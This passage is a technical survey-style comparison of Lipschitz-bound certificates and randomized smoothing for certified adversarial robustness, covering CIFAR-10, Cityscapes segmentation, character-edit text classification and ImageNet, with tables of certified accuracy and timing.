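On the same data, deterministic bounds were much faster to compute than smoothing certificates, usually by a factor of a hundred or more. Smoothing certified more inputs when it had enough samples and a network trained on noisy inputs, but usually fewer when the experimenters allowed only a few dozen samples or applied it to a network designed for a Lipschitz bound.

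### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Two certified accuracies are comparable only if they refer to the same test inputs, norm and radius. Each model should also have been trained for roughly that radius. Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet versions of LipNeXt, their Lipschitz network, for ℓ2 radius 36/255 (about 0.14) and for radius 1. The small-radius version classified 57.0% of unperturbed images correctly, compared with 41.0% for the large-radius version. Quoting the clean accuracy of one with the certified accuracy of the other would report a combination that neither version achieved.

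Clean accuracy matters because a designer can sacrifice it to certify more images. On CIFAR-10, an earlier Lipschitz design called AOL certified 49.0% of images at radius 108/255, while a LipNeXt with 256 million parameters certified 43.3%. But AOL classified only 71.6% of clean images correctly, compared with 85.0% for LipNeXt, and at radius 36/255 LipNeXt certified 73.2% of images and AOL 64.0%. A classifier that gives every input the same answer has a certified accuracy of 10% at every radius on CIFAR-10 but 50% on a balanced dataset with two classes, so a certified accuracy of 30% is respectable on CIFAR-10 but worse than a constant answer on the two-class dataset.

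Training data can matter more than the choice of certificate. When Hu and colleagues added images from a generative model to the CIFAR-10 training set, the certified accuracy of the same LipNeXt design at radius 108/255 rose from 43.3% to 54.9%. If only one side of a comparison had the extra images, the comparison would mostly measure their effect.

For smoothing, a comparison should also state the sample count n and the failure probability α. α makes little difference, but a small n can make a radius impossible to certify, however robust the classifier is. Abstentions should count as errors, since a Lipschitz network always returns an answer and a system that needs an answer can't use an abstention. The time per input should be measured on the same hardware and cover the whole procedure, including the statistics.

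A comparison can test both certificates on one network or test the best model for each. Brau and colleagues describe certified accuracy as a lower bound on the share of inputs that are both correctly classified and truly robust, so a higher figure can come from a more robust classifier or from a tighter certificate. Using one network for both certificates helps to separate these two causes, but the network has usually been trained to suit one of the certificates. Comparing the best models is more useful to someone choosing a method, but it mixes the effects of the certificate with those of network size, training and data.

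The previous section's comparisons of exact counting with sampling, such as the one between splitting noise and its randomized version, are cleaner tests than the experiments below.

### CIFAR-10 in 2019 and since

The 2019 paper by Cohen and colleagues included an early comparison of the two kinds of certificate. The strongest deterministic method in the comparison was one that Wong, Schmidt and colleagues published in 2018. It uses linear bounds on each ReLU and trains the network to keep them tight. Zico Kolter was an author of both papers, so the team making the comparison already knew the deterministic method.

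Cohen and colleagues compared two smoothed classifiers with the largest model that Wong and colleagues had released, a small residual network. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed classifier with a 110-layer network certified more images than the released model at every radius. The other smoothed classifier, which used the same small architecture as the released model, certified more images at all but the smallest radii.

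They gave two reasons for smoothing's advantage: it can use larger networks, and it doesn't limit what the base classifier can express. The test with the small architecture rules out the first reason. The second remains, because training for tight bounds restricts a network so severely that many of its weights end up at zero, whereas a smoothed classifier can use all of them. Smoothing also used far more computation at certification time, so the result doesn't show which method was better for a given amount of computation.

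This comparison is now mainly out of date, because Lipschitz networks have improved a great deal. At radius 72/255, or about 0.28, the best LipNeXt certified 68.6% of CIFAR-10 images and classified 92.7% of clean images correctly. Horváth and colleagues' smoothed single networks from 2022 certified 60.0% and 66.0% at the slightly smaller radius of 0.25. But the best LipNeXt used generated training images. Without them, LipNeXt certified about 59% at 0.28, so the two approaches are roughly level at this radius.

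Smoothing still seems to do better as the radius grows. The best LipNeXt certified 55.8% of images at radius 0.42, while one of the smoothed networks that Voráček and Hein tested certified 60.2% at radius 0.5, which is harder. This is weak evidence about the certificates themselves, because the networks differ in training and size, and the smoothed result comes from only 500 images, which gives a standard error of 2.2 percentage points.

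### Street scenes

Massena and colleagues made a more direct comparison in December 2025, in the segmentation experiments mentioned earlier. They used street scenes of about a million pixels each from Cityscapes, a set of photographs taken from cars. For the deterministic certificates, they used a Lipschitz version of DeepLabV3, a common convolutional design for segmentation. For the smoothing certificates, they used an unconstrained DeepLabV3 trained on noisy images and certified it with SegCertify, which Fischer, Baader and Vechev introduced in 2021.

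SegCertify runs the network on noisy copies of the image and counts the votes for each pixel. It then tests whether the leading class at each pixel is common enough for the chosen radius, and abstains on pixels that fail. The failure probability, 0.001 here, covers the whole image, so with probability at least 99.9%, all the certificates SegCertify issues for that image are true.

The table shows the share of pixels guaranteed to be correct, with abstentions counted as errors. For each sample count, Massena and colleagues chose the best of six noise levels:

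| ℓ2 radius | Method | Evaluations | Certified pixels | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz bound | 1 | 81.80% | about 0.1 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify, σ = 0.3 | 60 | 53.48% | 59.8 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify, σ = 0.2 | 80 | 83.13% | 62.1 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz bound | 1 | 77.34% | about 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify, σ = 0.4 | 60 | 38.91% | 60.3 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify, σ = 0.2 | 120 | 84.84% | 63.3 s |

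Which certificate does better at each radius depends on the sample count. At radius 0.17, smoothing is 38 points behind the deterministic certificate with 60 evaluations and 7.5 points ahead with 120.

The correction for a million simultaneous tests probably explains such a large jump. SegCertify starts by dividing α equally among the pixels, which leaves about one in a billion for each. At that level, certifying a radius of 0.17 takes at least 95 unanimous votes with σ = 0.2, 62 with σ = 0.3 and 51 with σ = 0.4. A budget of 60 votes therefore rules out every noise level below 0.4, so the network has to classify very noisy images. With 120 votes, σ = 0.2 becomes possible. Smoothing also certified slightly more pixels at radius 0.17 than at 0.1 because it had 120 votes per pixel instead of 80.

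Smoothing's lead of 1.3 points at radius 0.1 is too small to mean much. Massena and colleagues ran SegCertify on only 100 images because it was slow, but computed the Lipschitz bound for the whole test set. Results varied by less than a point across five repeats of each smoothing run, but that doesn't show how much the choice of images mattered. The lead at 0.17 is large enough to be convincing.

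The two percentages also come from different ways of counting. SegCertify certifies individual pixels to keep their class under any allowed perturbation. The Lipschitz figure is based on a bound on how many pixels a single perturbation could change, whichever pixels those are. Both percentages are valid lower bounds on accuracy under attack. Counting only pixels whose own certified radius is at least 0.1 would be closer to SegCertify's method, and could have lowered the Lipschitz network's score but not raised it.

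The timings suggest that most of the 600-fold difference was avoidable. At radius 0.17, doubling the evaluations from 60 to 120 added only 3 seconds, or about 0.05 seconds each. Nearly all of the minute must therefore have gone to other work, perhaps the statistical test that Massena and colleagues mention for each pixel. The result of that test depends only on the number of votes, and 120 evaluations allow only 121 possible counts, so a program could look up the results in a short table. Smoothing might then take 5 to 10 seconds per image, which is still 50 to 100 times as long as the Lipschitz bound takes and too slow for a moving car.

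Neither method certified a large perturbation. An ℓ2 radius of 0.1 covers a change of one brightness level in at most 650 of the image's 3.1 million values. Overall pixel accuracy can also stay high when small objects are missed. For the "person" class, Massena and colleagues measured the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by their combined area. This score was 47.4% on clean images, and its guaranteed minimum at radius 0.1 was 3.8%. An attacker limited to that radius might therefore remove nearly every pedestrian from the output, even though the guaranteed accuracy over all pixels is 81.80%. Real attacks may do much less damage, because the bound assumes that the attacker can choose the worst change to the scores at every pixel.

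The loss in clean accuracy is less clear. Massena and colleagues report clean accuracy of 92.07% for a Lipschitz network and 94.41% for an unconstrained network of the same design. But they trained that Lipschitz network only for accuracy, and its predictions were too fragile to certify at useful radii. The Lipschitz network they certified was presumably less accurate.

### Both certificates on one segmentation network

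Smoothing's lead with more samples could have come from a tighter certificate or a better network. To test this, Massena and colleagues ran SegCertify on a Lipschitz network and compared the result with that network's own bound. They used 128-by-128-pixel photographs from the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset, a radius of 0.1 and α = 0.01, and chose the best noise level for each sample count.

Smoothing needed more than 1,000 samples to certify more pixels than the Lipschitz bound, and at that point it took about 2,000 times as long per image. On Cityscapes, 80 samples had been enough to match the bound. Most of smoothing's success on Cityscapes therefore probably came from the unconstrained network, although the images, their size and α all differed between the two experiments.

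The Pet experiment shows that the Lipschitz bound leaves some robustness uncertified, since smoothing eventually overtook it on the same network. Attacks on 500 Pet images also suggest this, because the gap between the guaranteed accuracy and the accuracy under the strongest of three attacks widened as the radius grew. Part of that gap may come from adversarial examples that the attacks missed.

Smoothing may have needed so many samples partly because the network was built for large score gaps and not for noisy images. Such a network does best with little noise, but less noise requires more votes for the same radius. With σ = 0.05, a pixel needs at least 622 unanimous votes for a radius of 0.1. A network trained on noisy images could have used a higher σ and fewer samples, so the threshold of 1,000 may not apply to other networks.

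Massena and colleagues themselves concede that Lipschitz networks struggle to match the best smoothed segmentation models when those can use many samples.

### Text with a few changed characters

The natural measure of a perturbation to text is the Levenshtein distance, the number of single characters that an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) introduced LipsLev, a deterministic certificate for this distance, and compared it with RS-Del, a smoothing method.

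LipsLev applies the Lipschitz argument to a small convolutional network that reads text one character at a time. The network turns each character into a list of numbers, combines neighbouring characters with a convolution, sums the results over the text and computes a score for each class. An insertion changes the length of the text, so ordinary norms can't compare the layers' outputs before and after it. Abad Rocamora and colleagues use a distance that aligns the two output sequences as closely as possible, then sums the differences between matched entries and the sizes of unmatched ones.

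Each layer has a Lipschitz constant in this distance. For the first layer, it is the largest change that one edit can make to the list of numbers. For a convolution, it is the sum of the norms of its weight matrices, one for each position in the window. Training divides every layer by its constant, so one edit can change the gap between two scores by at most 1. If the top score is 2.7 above the second-highest, two edits cannot change the answer.

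RS-Del (Huang et al., 2023) makes thousands of copies of the input, deletes each character in each copy with probability 0.9, and counts the classifier's output on each copy as a vote. An edit has no effect on a copy if the edited character was deleted, so one edit can change at most about 10% of the votes.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran RS-Del on the networks they had trained for LipsLev. It used 1,000 samples to choose a class and 4,000 for the bound, with α = 0.05. They trained three networks for each dataset, which differ in the norm used inside the distance. The table shows the network on which LipsLev did best at one edit:

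| Dataset | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1 edit | Certified, 2 edits | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (four news topics) | LipsLev | 74.80% | 38.80% | 13.93% | 0.0097 s |
| AG-News | RS-Del | 48.20% | 4.60% | 0.90% | 1.68 s |
| SST-2 (film review sentences) | LipsLev | 69.69% | 18.69% | 1.83% | 0.0022 s |
| SST-2 | RS-Del | 56.42% | 21.10% | 3.82% | 0.69 s |
| Fake-News (real or fake) | LipsLev | 98.00% | 91.33% | 75.33% | 0.014 s |
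| Fake-News | RS-Del | 77.33% | 66.00% | 54.00% | 1.87 s |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | LipsLev | 74.57% | 31.37% | 5.90% | 0.0047 s |
| IMDB | RS-Del | 6.90% | 0.90% | 0.00% | 1.64 s |

LipsLev was about 100 to 1,100 times as fast as RS-Del, depending on the network. It also certified more texts on AG-News and Fake-News, but RS-Del certified more on SST-2 with all three networks.

The accuracy figures are not a fair test of smoothing, however, because the networks were trained on complete texts and RS-Del gave them texts with nine tenths of the characters missing. Smoothing also does badly on images when the network hasn't been trained on noise. RS-Del works with any classifier, so a user would normally train one on texts with deleted characters and wouldn't need the Lipschitz constraint on its weights. On held-out SST-2 sentences, the same small design reached 86% to 89% clean accuracy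 with ordinary training and 63% to 67% with the constraint.

RS-Del's 6.90% accuracy on IMDB is almost certainly an artefact, since reviews are either positive or negative and 6.90% is far worse than guessing. On another of the three IMDB networks, RS-Del averaged 48.36% clean accuracy with a standard deviation of 36 points across training runs. A likely cause is that Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested on the first 1,000 texts, and the usual release of IMDB lists all the negative reviews before the positive ones. If the smoothed classifier gave nearly every text the same answer, it would score close to 0% or 100%, depending on the answer.

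Smoothing's better result on SST-2 doesn't mean much either, because a classifier that always gives the same answer would have beaten both methods. Abad Rocamora and colleagues produced such a classifier by accident when they tried penalising a large Lipschitz constant instead of fixing it at 1. With the strongest penalty, one network had 56.2% clean accuracy and 55.7% under one edit, far above either method's figure in the table. Compared with a constant answer, the certificates are clearly useful only on Fake-News and, for a single edit, on AG-News, where a constant answer would score about 25%.

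The Fake-News figures in the table come from only 50 texts. On 1,000 texts, LipsLev had 95.90% clean accuracy and certified 88.93% at one edit and 75.97% at two. These results support LipsLev's figures in the table, but RS-Del's are less certain.

With text, unlike images, a computer can try every possible single edit. The texts in these experiments had at most about 86,000 one-edit variants each on AG-News and 34,000 on SST-2. Checking them all gives the exact answer with no failure probability. On the AG-News network in the table, 62.07% of texts were correctly classified and robust to every single edit, so LipsLev missed more than a third of the certificates it could have issued. On Fake-News it missed almost none, certifying 91.33% of texts when the exact figure was 92.00%.

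The exhaustive check took 29 seconds per AG-News text, about 17 times as long as RS-Del. It works for any classifier and certifies the classifier itself, so for one edit it is a practical alternative to smoothing when half a minute per text is acceptable. For two edits, the longer texts have billions of variants and the check becomes impractical.

### Smoothing a Lipschitz network

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (April 2025) combines the two approaches to get a larger certified radius from the same samples. The usual smoothing formula assumes the worst possible base classifier, whose score for the top class drops abruptly from 1 to 0 at a flat boundary. If the score has Lipschitz constant L, that drop must extend over a distance of at least 1/L. Shifting the cloud of noisy copies towards the boundary then lowers the average score more slowly, so the certified radius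 is larger.

The paper uses L = 4 and σ = 0.12 as an illustration. With these values, the fall extends over at least 0.25, about twice the noise level. For an image with an average top-class score of 0.9, the ordinary radius is 0.154 and the combined formula gives about 0.177, a gain of 15%. The gain shrinks as the average score approaches 1 or the noise level rises.

The method averages the network's scores, which can take any value between 0 and 1, instead of counting votes. The Clopper–Pearson bound applies only to counts, so the experiment used a confidence bound based on the observed variance of the scores.

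The paper tested the idea on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using 10,000 samples and α = 0.001. The model was LiResNet, a Lipschitz network, trained here on noisy images. The combined formula gave a certified accuracy closer to the accuracy under attack than the ordinary formula did. The attack targeted the base classifier, not the smoothed one, so it probably overstated the smoothed classifier's robustness, and the remaining gap may be smaller than it appears.

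These larger radii are approximations, not certificates, and the paper presents them that way. They rely on an estimate of L near each image, found by searching for the steepest nearby change in the scores. Like an attack, such a search can miss the worst point, which makes the estimate too low and the radius too large.

A guaranteed version seems possible for Lipschitz networks, because their layer-by-layer bound is close to the estimate:

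| Network and training noise | Estimated L near an image | Product of the layers' constants |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, none | 22 | 37 |
| LiResNet, σ = 0.5 | 4.8 | 6 |
| ResNet-110, none | 235 | 23 billion |
| ResNet-110, σ = 0.5 | 19 | 10 billion |

With the proven bound of 6, the same formula gives a radius of about 0.165 for the image above, which keeps about half of the gain. For ResNet-110, an ordinary 110-layer network, the proven bound is so large that the combined formula gives practically the same radius as the ordinary formula. Training on noise reduced that network's estimated sensitivity near the test images from 235 to 19, but nobody can yet turn such local estimates into tight guarantees for networks of this size.

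To combine smoothing with a Lipschitz certificate, the user must build a Lipschitz network and then run it thousands of times per image. The resulting radius is perhaps 7% larger than smoothing alone would give. The combination is therefore more useful for explaining why smoothed classifiers resist attacks beyond their certified radius than for certifying a deployed system.

### ImageNet

On ImageNet, smoothing certified more images than the best Lipschitz network at both of the radii for which Hu and colleagues report results, even with smoothed classifiers from 2019. The table sets LipNeXt, with 2 billion parameters, next to the 50-layer networks of Cohen and colleagues:

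| Classifier | ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, trained for radius 0.14 | 0.14 | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.25 | 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| LipNeXt, trained for radius 1 | 1.0 | 22.4% | 41.0% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 1.0 | 37% | 57% |

At radius 1, smoothing was ahead by nearly 15 points in certified accuracy and 16 points in clean accuracy. The gap is too large to be explained by sampling error from the 500 images used for the smoothing results (a standard error of about 2 points) or by the correction for false certificates (about one point).

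The comparison favours smoothing even though the radii in the first two rows differ. A certificate for radius 0.5 also holds at radius 0.14, so the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy at 0.14 was at least 49%.

Lipschitz networks started with low accuracy but are catching up. LiResNet, the earlier design in Hu and colleagues' comparison, certified 14.2% of images at radius 1 and classified only 18.8% of clean images correctly. LipNeXt more than doubled the clean accuracy. Increasing LipNeXt from 1 to 2 billion parameters raised certified accuracy only slightly, from 21.1% to 22.4%. Hu and colleagues suggest training on large collections of captioned images next, which might help more.

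Smoothing has also improved since 2019, largely because its base classifier can be any pretrained network. Hu and colleagues point to the use of diffusion models, a type of image generator, to remove the noise before classification. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) did this in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* with models others had already trained. They certified 71% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, up from 49% in 2019, so the gap between the approaches is wider than the table shows.

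The denoiser adds computation to smoothing, because every noisy copy has to pass through it before reaching the classifier. Even without a denoiser, smoothing takes far longer per image than LipNeXt. Hu and colleagues note that most tests of smoothing have been limited to 1,000 images or fewer because it takes so long. That is enough to establish a 15-point difference in accuracy, but a user who has to certify millions of images may not have the computing power to use the more accurate method.
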